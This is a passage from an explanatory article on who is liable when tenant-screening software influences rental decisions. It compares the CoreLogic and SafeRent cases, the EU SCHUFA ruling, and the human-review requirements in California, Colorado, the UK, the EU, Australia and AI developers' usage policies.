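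Some US public housing agencies have used camera footage to evict tenants over lease violations. These tenants have more to lose than private tenants, because a subsidized home is hard to replace, but they also have more protection. Federal rules require the agency to have good cause for an eviction, such as serious or repeated violations, and allow the tenant to examine the relevant documents before the hearing. A private landlord can wait for the lease to end and give no reason for not renewing it, so the tenant may never learn that a log contributed to the decision.

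## Who is legally responsible when a person has the last word?

In the United States, a landlord is responsible for turning away an applicant even if its employee only repeated the software's recommendation. Whether the software company shares that responsibility is less settled. In the most important ruling so far, *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (February 20, 2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit decided in favor of CoreLogic, whose CrimSAFE tool had flagged Mikhail Arroyo's shoplifting charge.

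### Why CoreLogic won

The trial court had ruled that the Fair Housing Act didn't apply to CoreLogic, because landlords, not CoreLogic, accept and reject tenants. The appeals court disagreed. The Act prohibits refusing to rent to someone for a discriminatory reason, but also makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" a home. The Supreme Court has interpreted those words as referring to the results of an action, so the defendant's line of business doesn't matter. Courts have considered claims against banks, insurers, real estate agents and a local government. The appeals judges added that in 1988 Congress let landlords exclude people convicted of making or selling illegal drugs. That exception would have been pointless if the Act didn't cover decisions based on criminal records.

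A screening company can therefore violate the Act, but the plaintiff has to prove that the company caused the harm. The court used a three-part test from the regulations of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The plaintiff must show that a practice causes, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect. The defendant can answer that the practice is necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same interest. Carmen Arroyo, who sued on her son's behalf, failed to prove causation, so the judges did not decide whether rejecting people over unproven charges was justified.

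She had to show more than that CoreLogic could have foreseen the denial. In 2017, in a case the city of Miami brought against Bank of America, the Supreme Court ruled that the Fair Housing Act requires a direct relation between the defendant's conduct and the injury. The housing market is so interconnected that one violation can affect people far removed from it, and Congress didn't intend the Act to compensate them all. Liability therefore normally ends at the first step after the defendant's conduct.

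CoreLogic supplied CrimSAFE, but the landlord, WinnResidential, chose which offenses counted and for how many years, which employees could see the full record, and what message appeared with a match. WinnResidential also decided whether a match should lead to a denial or to further investigation, and whether to accept the applicant. CoreLogic had told its customers to apply their own policies. The judges concluded that the connection between the tool and the denial was too indirect to hold CoreLogic liable.

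None of these choices required a careful look at Mikhail Arroyo's application. WinnResidential had made most of them before he applied, and the manager who turned him down couldn't see his record. The court treated the settings as the landlord's judgment, so CoreLogic could win without showing that anyone had reviewed his case.

### Four objections

Carmen Arroyo argued it should be enough that CrimSAFE made housing harder to obtain. The judges replied that many people's actions can do that, and that the Act doesn't provide a remedy for all of them.

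She also argued that CoreLogic could have prevented discriminatory policies by offering landlords fewer options, for example by leaving out old records and charges that never led to a conviction. But federal law lets screening companies report such charges for up to seven years. The judges thought that holding CoreLogic liable for supplying lawful information because a landlord might misuse it would extend liability far beyond the first step in the chain of causation.

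This answer is less convincing where the vendor's design limits the landlord's choices. In 2020 the trial court found, partly for this reason, that CoreLogic could be a cause of the denial. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, which supported the Arroyos' appeal, describes how CrimSAFE put certain traffic accidents in the same category as vandalism. A landlord who wanted to exclude vandals also had to exclude people with those traffic records. CoreLogic set that part of the policy, but the grouping played no role in the Arroyos' case, where the denial was over a shoplifting charge.

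She also objected that CoreLogic had kept the records from the leasing staff who needed them. But CrimSAFE gave every new user full access by default, and WinnResidential had turned that access off.

Her last argument relied on the "cat's paw" theory from employment law, named after a fable in which a monkey uses a cat's paw to pull chestnuts from a fire. Under this theory, an employer may be liable when a biased supervisor's false complaints lead an unbiased executive to fire someone. By analogy, she argued, CoreLogic would be responsible for a denial that WinnResidential merely passed on. The judges said the theory applies only when the decision-maker is a "mere conduit" for someone else. CoreLogic had supplied accurate information that met WinnResidential's own criteria, so any discriminatory policy was WinnResidential's.

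That conclusion seems to conflict with the landlord's own account, because WinnResidential had told the state that it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. The judges mention this in describing the background, but not when they reject the cat's-paw theory. Their conclusion is still defensible, since WinnResidential trusted CoreLogic to find the records, not to decide which ones should disqualify people. A vendor that also supplies the criteria might have a weaker defense.

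### What happened to the other claims

The appeals court didn't simply affirm the decision below:

| Claim against CoreLogic | Trial court | Appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| The Connecticut Fair Housing Center's claim of racial discrimination | Rejected after trial | Vacated, because the Center had no right to sue |
| Arroyo's claim of discrimination against Hispanic applicants | Rejected after trial | Affirmed, because CoreLogic didn't directly cause the denial |
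| Arroyo's claims of disability discrimination | Rejected before trial | Affirmed |
| Arroyo's credit-reporting claim | Upheld | Reversed |

The credit-reporting claim was about CoreLogic's demand for a power of attorney before it would release Mikhail Arroyo's file. In *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*, the trial judge, Bryant (2023), awarded him $1,000 in statutory damages and $3,000 in punitive damages, plus lawyers' fees. The appeals court reversed this because his mother never sent a copy of her court certificate with a visible seal, even after CoreLogic told her what it needed. She therefore couldn't show that she would have received the file if CoreLogic had asked for the right document from the start.

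The decision about the Center may matter more in the long run. The Center had spent money investigating CoreLogic and changing its own training, but in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that an organization can't gain the right to sue by spending money to oppose a practice. It needs a more direct injury, such as interference with a counseling service it runs. Fair housing groups brought several of the disputes over chatbots and listing sites, and some of these groups may now find it harder to sue, particularly in Connecticut, New York and Vermont, where the decision about the Center is binding.

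WinnResidential wasn't a defendant, because it had already settled with Carmen Arroyo. No court in this case ruled on whether the landlord broke the law by rejecting her son.

### The SafeRent lawsuit

Six days after Bryant ruled for CoreLogic in July 2023, a federal judge in Massachusetts let similar claims proceed against the same company, which had changed its name to SafeRent Solutions. The plaintiffs were Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, whose housing vouchers paid about 69% and 57% of their rent but didn't count toward their SafeRent Scores.

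In its motion to dismiss, SafeRent Solutions (2022) argued that landlords, not SafeRent, make housing decisions. Each landlord sets its own minimum score and can vary it with occupancy, or ask a low-scoring applicant for a larger deposit. Douglas's case supported this argument in one respect, because her prospective landlord first rejected her but accepted her on appeal despite her low score.

Louis offered Metropolitan Management Group references from another landlord and an employer, but the company replied that it didn't accept appeals and "cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening". She ended up in an apartment that cost $200 a month more, in an area with more crime.

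In *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Judge Kelley (2023) rejected SafeRent's argument. According to the complaint, landlords couldn't change the algorithm and didn't know how it weighed the data, so they chose a minimum score without knowing what it meant. SafeRent had also marketed the score as a way to "automate human judgment". Kelley reasoned that if all this was true, SafeRent effectively controlled the decision, even though the landlord had set the minimum score.

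SafeRent also objected that the plaintiffs had no figures on how many Black, Hispanic or voucher-holding applicants the score had excluded. The plaintiffs had relied on national data from October 2021, when the median credit score was 612 for Black, 661 for Hispanic and 725 for White consumers. Kelley accepted the inference that a score based largely on credit would disadvantage the groups with lower credit scores. She didn't require a more exact calculation at that stage because SafeRent kept its formula secret.

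The plaintiffs could also rely on Massachusetts law, which prohibits aiding or abetting housing discrimination. A company can be liable for that without making the final decision. However, Kelley dismissed the consumer-protection claims because nothing in the complaint suggested conduct bad enough to count as unfair under the consumer-protection statute.

### What SafeRent agreed to

SafeRent settled the case before trial. In the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), it denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay up to $2.275 million. Of this, $1.175 million was for rejected applicants, administrative costs and payments of up to $10,000 each to Louis and Douglas. The remaining $1.1 million was for lawyers' fees, and any part of it the judge didn't award would go to the applicants.

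SafeRent also agreed to change its products for five years. The terms depend on which version of the score a landlord uses:

- **The "affordable" version** may no longer include a tenant-screening score or an accept/decline recommendation based on one. The landlord receives only the underlying information.
- **The "market" and "no-credit" versions** may still include a score and a recommendation, but only if the landlord certifies that the applicant isn't currently using a voucher. Without that certification, the landlord again receives only the underlying information.

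SafeRent may use a new score for voucher holders if the National Fair Housing Alliance, or another organization that both sides accept, finds it valid for them. It may also pass on an ordinary credit score from a third party, provided it identifies the source. A landlord could therefore still reject a voucher holder for a low credit score. SafeRent doesn't have to investigate who has a voucher, so it relies largely on landlords to certify this honestly.

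The settlement returns some of the screening work to the landlord. A manager who used to receive "decline" for a voucher holder must now read the file and decide whether an old debt matters when a public agency pays most of the rent. The settlement makes an individualized assessment possible but doesn't require one.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts made the settlement final on November 20, 2024, in its *Final Approval Order*. The judge kept authority to enforce it for five years after SafeRent confirms its changes. The order isn't an admission or evidence of liability, and it resolves only the claims against SafeRent, not those against Metropolitan.

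### Why the two cases ended differently

The product and the stage of the case both help to explain the difference:

| | CrimSAFE in Connecticut | SafeRent Score in Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
| What the landlord chose | Which kinds of records counted, and for how long | The minimum score |
| What the vendor controlled | The database, matching and offense categories | The data, weights and formula |
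| Could the landlord see the reasons? | Yes, unless it turned off access | Not how the score was calculated, according to the complaint |
| When the court ruled | After a ten-day trial and an appeal | Before any evidence |
| What the plaintiffs needed | Proof that CoreLogic directly caused the denial | Plausible allegations |

The procedural stage probably matters more than it first appears. CoreLogic also failed to get the Connecticut case dismissed in 2019, and the next year the trial court thought a reasonable judge or jury could find that the company had caused the denial. The court ruled for CoreLogic on the fair housing claims only after hearing the evidence at trial. SafeRent might have won at trial too, by showing that landlords often overrode its scores. Kelley noted that the Connecticut court had ruled on a full record about a different product.

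Still, the design of the SafeRent Score would have given the plaintiffs a better argument at trial. WinnResidential could have found out that "Record(s) Found" meant a shoplifting charge and considered whether the charge mattered. Metropolitan could see that a score was below its minimum but could not find out how the formula had treated a debt or what difference a voucher would have made. If the formula was discriminatory, that policy originated with SafeRent. Under the Connecticut ruling, SafeRent could reply that the landlord chose to rely on the score and made the final decision. No appeals court has said how strong that defense is when the landlord can't examine the formula.

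### Europe's SCHUFA ruling

European data protection law focuses more on what the recipient does with a score. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. This rule might seem not to cover a company that calculates scores when its customer makes the final decision.

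A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, for information about her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general explanation but kept the weighting secret, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. On December 7, 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. A German court had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan if the score was too low.

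The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank couldn't explain a score that SCHUFA had calculated. SCHUFA could explain it, but the rules on automated decisions wouldn't require it to.

The case was about a loan, but the reasoning refers to contracts in general and would presumably apply to a tenant score. Suppose a landlord receives 50 reports with a red light, and a manager rejects 49 of those applicants by clicking "confirm". In Connecticut, those clicks would help the software company show that the landlord made the decisions. In the EU, the 49 rejections would be evidence that the landlord draws strongly on the score, so the company might be making automated decisions itself. If the manager instead read the files and accepted 20 of the 50, the company would have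 a better argument in the EU too that the landlord made the decisions. The Court didn't say how much a landlord must rely on a score to count as drawing strongly on it.

The consequences also differ. The SCHUFA ruling allows a credit agency to produce the score only under one of Article 22's exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent, and with safeguards for that person. It doesn't make the agency liable for discrimination.

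### When the landlord says it trusted the report

The Connecticut ruling gives software companies a reason to keep a person formally in charge. CoreLogic's instruction to verify the results helped the company in court, although it didn't help Mikhail Arroyo. At very little cost, a company can have much of what protected CoreLogic if it lets customers choose the settings, tells them to verify the results and states that the decision is theirs.

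There is a reasonable case for the court's approach. If vendors were liable for every customer's decision, they might withhold lawful information that a careful landlord could use well, or impose one policy on everyone. Landlords also know things that vendors don't. WinnResidential, for example, knew about Mikhail Arroyo's disability.

But this reasoning works only if the landlord accepts the responsibility that the vendor disclaims. WinnResidential said it relied on CoreLogic, which said the decision was WinnResidential's. Metropolitan told Louis it couldn't override the result, while SafeRent told the court that landlords decide. An applicant who hears only one side may complain to the wrong company and lose months.

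Trusting the report should be a weak legal defense for the landlord. The landlord itself turns the applicant away, so it can't argue, as CoreLogic did, that someone else's decision came between its actions and the denial. The Supreme Court held in *Meyer v. Holley* (2003) that ordinary rules of employer liability apply under the Fair Housing Act, so a company is generally liable for what its leasing agents do at work. A disparate-impact claim doesn't require proof of discriminatory intent, so a landlord can be liable for using a score even if it didn't know the formula was biased.

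### What the landlord still owes the applicant

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a landlord's adverse-action notice must name the screening company and say that the applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it. It must also say that the screening company didn't make the decision and can't explain it, so the applicant learns that the landlord decided.

These notices didn't work well in the two lawsuits. WinnResidential sent the Arroyos a letter saying that CoreLogic hadn't made the decision, but according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, they never received it. Metropolitan wrote to Louis that the screening service "has denied" her tenancy, though the notice is supposed to say nearly the opposite.

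A landlord also has to consider requests for reasonable accommodation, meaning a change to its usual rules that a disabled person needs. For example, if someone asks a landlord to disregard a debt from a long hospital stay, the landlord can't refuse just because the software has no field for such requests.

The table shows how responsibility would probably be divided in five situations under US law.

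| Why the landlord rejected the applicant | Is the screening company responsible? | Is the landlord responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| The report contains another person's conviction | Yes, if it didn't use reasonable procedures to prevent such errors | It must send the notice, so that the applicant can dispute the record |
| The landlord excludes everyone with a criminal charge | Probably not, after the CoreLogic ruling | Yes, if the rule has an unjustified disparate impact |
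| A secret formula ignores vouchers | Unsettled | Possibly, for relying on the score |
| The manager couldn't see the record because head office had turned off access | Probably not | It answers for the denial if the denial was unlawful |
| Nobody considered a disability request | Probably not | Yes, if the request was reasonable |

A secret scoring formula is the most difficult case, because the landlord may be liable for a flaw that only the vendor can fix. The landlord can stop using the score or demand evidence that it is fair, but a small landlord has little power to get that evidence.

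### The status of HUD's guidance and rule

HUD used to take a stricter view of screening companies. In its 2024 guidance on screening rental applicants, it said that both landlords and screening companies must avoid discrimination, and that landlords remain responsible when they outsource the screening. HUD also joined the U.S. Department of Justice in supporting the Arroyos' appeal. The judges rejected the idea that the Act excludes screening companies, as the government had asked, but they did not grant its request to send the case back for a new decision on causation.

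The 2024 screening guidance has probably been revoked, so landlords and tenants shouldn't rely on it now. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports that HUD has revoked guidance documents it considers inconsistent with the text of the Fair Housing Act. Revoking the screening guidance wouldn't change the Act itself, because guidance only explains how an agency interprets the law.

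On January 14, 2026, HUD (2026) proposed removing its disparate-impact rule, including the three-part test that the judges applied in the CoreLogic case. A later HUD document, which also covers the department's civil rights rules for federally funded programs, still describes the removal as a proposal. The removal was apparently unfinished in mid-September, when the National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026) described the administration as moving to eliminate the standard.

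The Supreme Court has recognized disparate-impact claims under the Act itself, so removing the rule wouldn't abolish them. HUD says courts should decide whether and how such claims apply, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). Without a federal regulation setting out what each side must prove, the test might vary more by region. CoreLogic's victory would probably stand, because the requirement of a direct connection comes from the Supreme Court, not from HUD.

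States can still enforce their own laws. On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable, including in housing. New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rules, which cover housing, in December 2025. The National Law Review's *MBA Sues New Jersey Over Disparate Impact Rule* reports that the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block them. The association objects that a challenger wouldn't have to show that a company's policy caused a disparity among that company's own applicants. If the association is right about what the rules require and they survive the lawsuit, a tenant in New Jersey might have an easier case to prove than Carmen Arroyo did.

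## Which rules require human involvement, and how do they define it?

Few laws require a person to approve a rental decision before it takes effect. Some laws apply only if no person took a real part in the decision. Others let a rejected applicant ask for a human review afterwards. The table compares five sets of rules.

| Rule | Rental decisions it covers | When a person gets involved | What the reviewer must know and be able to change | Who enforces it |
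|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's privacy regulations, from January 1, 2027 | Providing or denying housing, if no person is sufficiently involved | Before the decision, which takes it outside the rules, or on appeal | Must understand the output, analyze it with other relevant information and be able to change the decision | The state privacy agency and the attorney general |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, from January 1, 2027 | Lease decisions that software materially influences, including some prices and terms | On request, after an adverse outcome | Must consider the underlying evidence, understand the main factors and be able to override | The attorney general only |
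| The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Any decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, if no person is meaningfully involved | On request, after the decision | The Act doesn't define this | The Information Commissioner |
| The EU AI Act | Probably tenant scores that assess creditworthiness | While the system is in use | Must understand the system's limits and be able to disregard its output | National authorities |
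| Australia's Privacy Act, from December 10, 2026 | Decisions that significantly affect a person's rights or interests | No review required | Nothing | The Information Commissioner |

### California's three conditions

Businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions must comply with California's rules from January 1, 2027, according to the state privacy regulator's announcement, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (CPPA, 2025). Significant decisions include those about housing (Mondaq, *CPPA Adopts ADMT, Cybersecurity and Risk Assessment Regulations*).

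The rules cover only technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that the business uses the output to decide "without human involvement". The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the definition of human involvement. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyze the output, along with any other relevant information
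- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The definition requires all three conditions. An employee who is allowed to override the software but doesn't understand its score doesn't count as involved, and neither does an expert whose boss won't let her change the result. The definition sets no minimum time for the review.

If nobody meets the conditions, the business must tell people beforehand that it uses the technology, explain on request how it reached a decision, and let them opt out. It can skip the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. If somebody does meet them, the applicant has no right under these rules to advance notice, an explanation, an opt-out or an appeal.

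Many landlords are exempt in any case. The regulations apply only to businesses that California's privacy act already covers (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). These are mainly companies with annual revenue above roughly $26 million and companies that trade in large amounts of personal data.

### Colorado's right to a review

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, but Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations. Legislators couldn't agree on changes and postponed its effective date from February to June 2026, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts. They replaced the law in May 2026, before it took effect.

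The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. The state's Department of Law adopted detailed rules in November 2026, but they still need a formal legal opinion and publication. Enforcement may start late because the AI company xAI has challenged the law in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the rules' adoption to ask the court to block the law, and the attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

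The law applies if software "materially influenced" a decision about someone's access to a lease, whether or not a person took part in the decision. The software's output must have been more than a minor factor and must have affected the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. Clerical uses don't count as material influence.

Rejecting an application or declining to renew a lease fits this definition. Recommending a rent for every one-bedroom in a building probably doesn't, since it isn't a decision about an individual, but setting a higher security deposit for one applicant could. Routine scheduling and customer service are exempt. So is a chatbot that only answers questions, if it isn't intended for such decisions and its terms of use prohibit using it for them. A chatbot that tells a renter she doesn't qualify would be hard to fit into that exemption.

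A landlord who uses covered software must give advance notice of it. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, the landlord must explain the decision and the software's role in plain language. The applicant can then ask to correct wrong data and request a "meaningful human review", which the landlord must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The reviewer must be trained and have authority to approve, change or override the decision. She must consider the available relevant evidence and not "default to the system output". She also needs enough information to understand the software's purpose, its limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind the result. This comes close to full information, though the definition doesn't mention an error rate. A tenant could argue that a high error rate is one of the limitations the reviewer must understand.

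Vendors must give landlords a description of the software's known limitations and, where applicable, instructions for human review. A small landlord who could never have negotiated for this information will be entitled to it, although vendors may withhold trade secrets.

The law also weakens a vendor's defense that the landlord made the final decision. If a lease decision breaks Colorado's existing discrimination laws, a court divides the fault between landlord and vendor. The vendor can be liable if the landlord used the software as intended and the software materially influenced the decision. A contract can't shift that liability to the landlord. CoreLogic's argument that its customer made the decision would probably have been less effective under this standard.

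### What Colorado's draft rules added

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) shows how the state first interpreted meaningful review. The department revised the draft in October and again before adopting it, so the final rules may differ.

Under the August draft, the reviewer should, whenever feasible, be someone who didn't make the original decision and doesn't work under the person who did. Senior managers must not steer the review, and the landlord must protect the reviewer from retaliation. The software must not assist in the review.

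In one of the draft's examples, software predicts that a tenant is unlikely to pay, partly because of past lease violations, and the management company decides not to renew her lease. She then gets a copy of her data and sees that it leaves out investigations that cleared her of some violations. The reviewer has to consider her evidence, because checking whether the software worked properly would not supply the missing information.

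In a second version of the example, the data are correct, and the tenant has always paid on time and never broken a rule. The reviewer suspects a fault and audits the software. If the company can't fix it, the reviewer must take a fresh look at the tenant's evidence. The example doesn't cover cases where the software worked as designed but the prediction still looks wrong, which may be more common.

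The draft lists seven factors for deciding whether a review is commercially reasonable, including the harm to the consumer, the cost and the company's size. It presumes that a review is reasonable when the denial of a basic need is severe and irreversible, and it treats the non-renewal as such a case. The company can rebut this presumption by showing that a review is technically or financially impossible or couldn't change the result. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that the adopted rules also specify when a company may decline a review.

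Under the draft, a landlord who couldn't accurately explain the main reasons for the software's influence would also break the law. "Internal standards or policies" would be too vague a reason, while a credit score and length of employment would be specific enough. A landlord who relied on a risk score would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. This would be hard for a landlord who receives only a number from a secret formula, though the draft also protected trade secrets.

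A tenant's right to correct data covers records such as evictions, but not scores or predictions. Under the draft, however, the landlord would have to repeat the decision with the corrected record if the tenant asked. If the landlord got the data from someone else and had no documents to support them, the tenant's word alone would be enough to establish the error.

These protections may come too late for an applicant. Suppose a landlord rejects her on March 1 and sends the explanation on March 31, the last permitted day. She requests a review immediately, and the landlord replies on May 15, after the 45 days the draft allows. By then someone else has probably moved in. The draft says the landlord should suspend the rejection during the review "where possible", but it doesn't say whether that means keeping the apartment empty. The right to a review is much more useful to a tenant facing non-renewal,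 because she still lives in her apartment.

### The same employee under two definitions

In a hypothetical case, a leasing employee has two minutes for each application, and her screen shows only the word "decline". The landlord allows her to override the software, but she confirms the rejection.

In California, this decision counts as automated because she doesn't have the relevant information and so can't analyze it, even though she has the authority to change the decision and may know what "decline" means. If the landlord is large enough to be covered, it must give the applicant notice and an opt-out or an appeal.

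Colorado's law also applies, for a different reason. The recommendation affected the outcome, so the applicant can request a review. The two minutes the employee spent wouldn't count as that review, because she looked at no evidence and followed the software by default.

Now suppose the landlord shows her the full screening report next to the recommendation. She still has two minutes and still confirms the rejection.

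| What the employee sees | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Only "decline" | The decision is automated | The law applies |
| "Decline" and the full report, which she reads | The decision is probably not automated | The law still applies if the recommendation affected the outcome |

In California, a landlord can avoid the rules by giving the reviewer a better review screen and making sure she uses it. This helps applicants because she might notice a wrong date of birth, but if she misses it, they have lost the right to appeal. In Colorado, applicants keep that right even if the landlord provides a better screen. However, the landlord also has less reason to pay for one, because the law doesn't require anyone to look at an application before it is rejected.

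### Meaningful involvement in Britain

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* works more like California's rules. A decision counts as fully automated unless a person took a meaningful part in it. Parliament didn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. A minister can also make regulations that decide whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular kinds of cases.

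The employee who sees only "decline" would probably fail this test too. The applicant would then have the right to get information about the decision, make her case, have a person intervene and contest the result. These rights are less specific than Colorado's because the Act doesn't state what the person who intervenes must look at.

The same Act contains a looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Under that wording, an override button would be enough for the employee's decision to count as human, even if she never used it. The test for landlords requires her to have taken a meaningful part in the decision.

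The new provisions came fully into force on February 5, 2026. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the change as a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. A British landlord may now let software reject an applicant on its own in more cases than before, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The data protection regulator began consulting on new guidance in March 2026.

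LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide from London's local government innovation office and the law firm Shoosmiths, adds that human review can be a duty in itself as well as a way to avoid the rules on automated decisions. The review should be timely and competent, and more than a "token gesture".

### The EU AI Act and tenant scores

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates certain systems as high-risk whether or not a person makes the final decision. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Businesses that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't generally require overseers to approve each decision.

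The Act's high-risk list does not name tenant screening, but it includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or calculate their credit score. According to the preamble, such scores can determine access to housing. A tenant score based mainly on debts and payment history therefore probably counts as high-risk. A tool that only checks references or predicts property damage is harder to classify. A vendor could argue that its product measures reliability as a tenant, not creditworthiness, and a court may have to decide.

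Once the high-risk duties apply, a rejected tenant could also ask the landlord to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, as it must for the right to object to automated decisions at issue in the SCHUFA case.

### Disclosure in Australia

From December 10, 2026, Australia's reform requires organizations covered by the Privacy Act to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information they use in automated decisions and what kinds of decisions these are. The duty also applies when a person makes the decision but software does something "substantially and directly related" to it, so adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily avoid the duty. The reform doesn't give rejected applicants a right to human review, and a general privacy policy won't tell them why they were rejected. Most businesses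 with a turnover of AU$3 million or less are exempt from the Privacy Act, so the duty doesn't apply to many landlords and small agencies.

State tenancy laws limit what data goes into the software. Since May 2025, landlords and agents in Queensland have had to use a standard application form and offer at least two ways to apply, including one that doesn't go through a third party's online platform. An applicant can therefore apply without giving her data to a platform, though the landlord could still enter the form into screening software.

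### What AI developers require

A landlord who asks a general-purpose chatbot to compare applicants may face a stricter rule in the chatbot's terms of use than in local law. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in housing without human review. Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans automated decisions that have a material detrimental impact on individual rights in areas such as housing, unless a human supervises them.

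Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review AI output used in decisions about housing eligibility, including leases, before the decision is final. The business must also disclose that it uses AI. But when it announced the policy, Anthropic said these requirements apply to consumer-facing uses and not to dealings between businesses. A screening tool that shows its recommendation only to the landlord might therefore fall outside them, even though the applicant bears the consequences.

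None of the three policies specifies how much of an application the reviewer must read, or how the developer would check that a review took place. Developers monitor their services for misuse, but a request to rank 12 applicants looks the same whether the landlord then reads all 12 files or accepts the first name on the list. The terms are a contract between the developer and its customer, so a rejected applicant generally can't enforce them, and may not know which model the landlord used.

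### Nominal reviewers and small landlords

The main dispute is over what should trigger a requirement for human involvement. A landlord can avoid a rule that covers only fully automated decisions by having someone approve whatever the software recommends. But a rule that covers every decision influenced by software also applies to an owner with two apartments who glances at a score.

An early draft of California's regulations also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, such as a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. The agency dropped this in May 2025 after widespread criticism. Governor Gavin Newsom had urged it not to stifle the AI industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. Legal commentary in the National Law Review advises that companies can avoid the "burdensome compliance activities"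 through sufficient human involvement.

Meeting the three conditions takes more than hiring someone to click "confirm", but a landlord initially decides for itself whether its staff meet them. Suppose a landlord receives 10,000 applications a year and pays reviewers $30 an hour. Spending two minutes on each application would cost $10,000 a year, while spending 20 minutes would cost $100,000. If the landlord chooses two minutes and declares its reviewers sufficiently involved, it sends no notices about automated decisions. Applicants then have little reason to suspect a violation, so they are unlikely to complain to the regulator.

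Colorado's law closes this gap but gives small landlords more work. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that, unlike its predecessor, the law has no exemption for small businesses that use the software. Suppose an owner who manages four apartments alone uses a ranking to help her choose among 30 applicants for a vacancy. The other 29 may each be entitled to an explanation, and at 20 minutes each, these would take almost ten hours to write. If one of the applicants requests a review, she has no colleague to conduct it. Under the August draft, whether she had to offer a review would have depended partly on the size of her business, but "commercially reasonable" limits only the review requirement, not the explanations.

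In August the department also asked the public to help choose between two tests for when an AI tool is covered, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. Its October draft moved closer to California's standard but added a rebuttable presumption of influence, as National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026) reports. The presumption matters because a tenant can hardly prove what an employee was thinking. It requires the landlord to show that the recommendation didn't influence the decision.

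Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argues on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this presumption goes beyond the law and should be narrower. He also objects that the state published no estimate of compliance costs and asks for at least 12 months to prepare. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy organizations urge the state to strengthen the rules.

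Enforcement may be lighter than either side expects. Tenants can't sue under the new law, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The Colorado General Assembly budgeted $46,190 for the Department of Law to implement the law in its first fiscal year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time position. The department has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt.

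The broader trigger seems better for applicants, because a wrong "decline" does the same harm whether or not someone clicked to approve it. The burden on small landlords is a good reason to simplify what they must send, but exempting them would leave applicants unprotected when their landlords may know least about how a score works. A small landlord in Colorado can also avoid most of the work by buying a report without a score, ranking or recommendation and judging the records herself, because the law exempts software that only organizes information for a person to review.

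## How can a landlord make human review effective?

A landlord can have a reviewer judge the records before seeing the software's recommendation, assign appeals to a second person, and measure how many mistakes both reviewers miss. Researchers have tested parts of this procedure on law students, clinicians and online volunteers, but not on leasing staff. Only some of those parts worked, so a landlord who adopts the procedure should check whether it works in its own offices.

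### The procedure

Suppose screening software recommends rejecting an applicant because of an eviction record.

1. The reviewer opens the application, the court record and the landlord's written criteria. Her screen doesn't show the score or verdict yet.
2. She answers a few factual questions, such as whether the dates of birth match and how the case ended. She then records a provisional decision: accept, reject or "can't tell yet".
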